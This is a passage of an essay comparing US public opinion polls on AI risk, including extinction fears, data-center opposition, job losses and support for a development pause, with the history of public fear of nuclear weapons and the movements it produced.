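AI companies' statements about risk have a less exact parallel in the nuclear record. Reagan's officials alarmed people by making nuclear war sound survivable, while AI executives have signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI and continued to build it. Both groups gave the public somebody to blame. Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% did not have much.

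The polls show no clear effect from the September warnings. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, the September result of 53% was little different from March. Gallup's figure for technology was 1% in both August and September, although the September survey began on the first of the month, so many of the interviews may have come before Coxon's resignation. However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from September 18–21, reports growing concern. Perhaps the warnings made extinction seem more likely without changing what people expected from AI in their own lives. The warnings of 1945 and 1946 had a similar limitation, because most people already believed that the bomb was terrible.

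Concern about AI is also becoming partisan, which the nuclear freeze largely avoided. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. But in Labow's AP-NORC survey, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, and about eight in ten adults overall, wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. A campaign about control might therefore keep more Republican support than one about extinction.

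### Data centers and jobs

The clearest public action against AI so far has been local. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers, the buildings that house AI computers, in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 72% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said that AI faces a test of public acceptance when it gets a physical location.

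The suburban revolt against the Sentinel antimissile sites is a close precedent for opposition to data centers. The government responded to that revolt by moving the missiles. Opponents of data centers cite utility bills, water use and air pollution, Capital B reported. A company could meet these objections by paying for its own power or building in a less populated county, but neither would make its AI safer. Votes against data centers may still slow construction, and politicians who have other reasons to restrain AI now know that many voters will listen to them.

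Job losses are a more personal harm. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce American jobs over twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year before. Job loss is probably the closest parallel to strontium-90 in milk, because it affects people's families and doesn't depend on imagining a catastrophe.

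Jain thinks opinion will move quickly once AI's dangers stop being theoretical. Voters in the *Argument* survey opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but they did not oppose one in software engineering or manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain also compares the issue to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened.

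The fallout scare supports this prediction, since alarm peaked when contamination did. People worried about contaminated milk got a treaty that prevented most new fallout but did not stop the arms race. Similarly, voters worried about their jobs may want a jobs guarantee or a basic income, neither of which would make a loss of control over AI less likely. Jain's poll suggests they would support both policies if AI caused widespread harm.

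### A pause and the problem of partial success

The freeze was popular because it was simple and bound both superpowers. The obvious equivalent for AI is a pause in developing powerful systems, but this has less support so far. In a Quinnipiac poll with four options, 30% said US companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slower development to a halt.

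Quinnipiac found 30% support for an AI pause, but its question concerned only American companies. In the late 1950s, most Americans opposed a halt to nuclear testing by the United States alone but supported one that also bound the Soviet Union. Support for an AI pause might likewise rise above 30% if the question included China.

Americans agree much more on milder measures. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But safety standards are harder to campaign for than a halt. Meyer observes in *How to Save the World* that movements form around demands short enough to fit on a placard, and few people would march for an auditing requirement. A legislature can also grant part of a movement's demand, as the House did with the freeze in 1983.

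A law that required safety tests but let companies keep building stronger systems could affect public attention the same way the Partial Test Ban Treaty did. It might do real good but also convince most people that somebody was dealing with the problem. This prediction is based on history, and recent polls are a poor test of it. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and a year later YouGov's measure of extinction fear was ten points lower. But few Americans had probably heard of the declaration, and Pew's measure barely moved. The initial excitement over chatbots may also have faded by then.

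### Benefits, complexity and competing issues

Boyer thought that hopes for peaceful uses of atomic energy had reduced fear of the bomb, although he had little evidence. AI allows a better test of this idea because people can try it themselves. In a 2025 YouGov poll, 56% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected a positive effect on society, compared with 19% of everyone else. In a March poll, 62% of people who had watched others use AI but never tried it expected mostly or entirely negative effects (YouGov, 2026).

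Some of this difference must arise because people who dislike AI avoid it. Using AI also doesn't seem to reassure people about extinction. At the end of 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it might end the human race, compared with 36% of all adults. Most adults under 30 use chatbots, according to Pew, and concern has grown fastest in their age group. People also judge AI's benefits differently from field to field. In a March survey by Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), respondents were almost evenly divided over whether AI would help or harm health care, while 64% expected it to harm education, ten points more than a year earlier.

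AI's technical complexity has not kept people from having opinions about it. Seventy percent told Gallup they were somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI. They were probably overrating themselves, but the result suggests that they don't feel shut out of the subject. Meyer quotes a 1982 column by Russell Baker, who argued that people questioned economists because bad economic theories put them out of work, but had not yet been provoked into questioning nuclear strategists. By Baker's reasoning, AI experts should expect more scrutiny than the strategists got.

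In both 1946 and 2016, many people interviewed about nuclear weapons were content to leave the problem to the authorities. That may be harder with AI. Besides distrusting the companies, 39% of adults in Labow's survey trusted neither party to handle AI well. But distrust can lead to resignation as easily as to protest. Activists against nuclear weapons differed from other people in thinking they could make a difference, and these polls did not measure whether people think they can make a difference with AI.

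AI also competes with a war and high prices for voters' attention. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about eight in ten registered voters wanted the next Congress to make the cost of living one of its highest priorities, and seven in ten said the same of ending the war. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) also lists the economy, health care and Iran at the top. The Vietnam War similarly drew attention away from nuclear weapons. But concern about nuclear weapons stayed low for years after that war ended, so peace with Iran would not necessarily make voters more concerned about AI.

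### How AI differs from the bomb

More than a billion people use AI, while almost nobody outside the armed forces and weapons laboratories has ever handled a nuclear weapon. Missiles in silos were easy to forget, but AI is in people's phones and offices. They are unlikely to forget that it exists, though they may well forget that anybody considers it dangerous. Familiarity could make a warning seem absurd to someone who uses a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning meals, but it could also help that person notice when the technology becomes better than they are at their job.

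Because private companies build AI, the public has more ways to act on its concerns than it had with nuclear weapons. Americans who feared nuclear war could lobby their own government, but arms control also required Soviet agreement. AI companies need land, electricity, customers and staff, so a county or state can obstruct them without a treaty. International competition still matters, because many people will oppose restraints that they think would let China take the lead. The freeze campaign faced a similar objection about the Soviet Union, and it never had a way to put pressure on the Soviet government.

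The lull in public concern after 1963 lasted about fifteen years, and nuclear weapons were still recognizably the same kind of weapons at the end of it. AI can change more than that in a year, so a lull of even two or three years could cover most of the period in which governments might have acted. It is less clear whether frequent advances would keep reviving public attention or whether people would get used to them. So far, public perceptions have lagged well behind the technology. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI was worse than people at giving medical advice fell by only five points, and the share who said so about driving a car fell by seven.

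AI has also not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Hardly anyone doubted the atomic bomb's power after 1945, but experts disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. People also disagree about what they fear from AI. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. In 2023, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did. Nuclear war still seems plausible to many people, and in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% picked it as one of the three most likely causes of human extinction.

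This difference has limited importance. A year after Hiroshima, half of American adults said they were not at all worried, so a dreadful example does not guarantee lasting concern. Hiroshima mainly affected what people believed, and more than a quarter of voters already say they believe in the AI catastrophe. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make the issue salient. The history of nuclear accidents and false alarms suggests that even a crisis might not be enough, unless it were public, American and tied to a decision that voters could reverse.

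### What advocates and critics take from the history

Meyer's advice to peace campaigners would also suit AI campaigners. He tells organizers to keep their groups alive through the years when few people listen, watch for openings, try far more often than they expect to succeed, and claim modest results as victories. The nuclear record supports the advice about keeping groups alive well. Forsberg's proposal spread quickly because peace groups that had survived the 1970s were there to adopt it. Claiming modest victories is riskier, since the celebration of 1963 probably helped end the movement that had earned it. Organizers need such victories to keep their members, but when they announce one, other people may conclude that they can stop worrying.

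Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their history of the Baruch Plan partly to draw lessons for controlling powerful new technologies. Public pressure influenced Truman but could not make the Soviets agree. A global AI agreement would likely face the same difficulty, even if frightened American voters demanded one.

Critics of fear can also find good evidence in the nuclear record. Mueller's case that nuclear fear did harm is mainly about officials, so it is a weak argument against informing the public about AI. The public's support for the hydrogen bomb in 1950 is more worrying for AI campaigners. Someone who accepts that AI could be powerful enough to end humanity, and who doubts that China will stop, might likewise conclude that the United States must build it first. Rabinowitch's regret about a "half-educated" public applies to any campaign that describes the danger more vividly than the remedy.

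The historian Spencer Weart has considered a similar question about climate change. According to the introduction to his interview in Bunk's *What Good Is Fear?*, psychologists have found in experiments that frightening messages can paralyze people, but the journalist David Roberts replied that experiments are too short to show how a society responds. The nuclear record gives Roberts some support, because *The Day After* moved few viewers to act, while years of fear accompanied two large movements. But those movements also had a proposal that people thought might work, and in 1951, when there was fear but no such proposal, no movement against the weapons emerged.

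The nuclear record cannot be used to predict when public concern about AI will rise or fall. The American waves of nuclear fear peaked at unequal intervals and then stopped, and the polls on AI cover only about five years, during which the main series differ on whether concern fell at all. The history gives good reason to expect that concern about AI could decline while the danger remained, and that a limited law or agreement could speed the decline. It is not enough to determine whether the alarm of September 2026 was the start of a wave, its peak, or a brief rise like those that followed nuclear threats after 1989.
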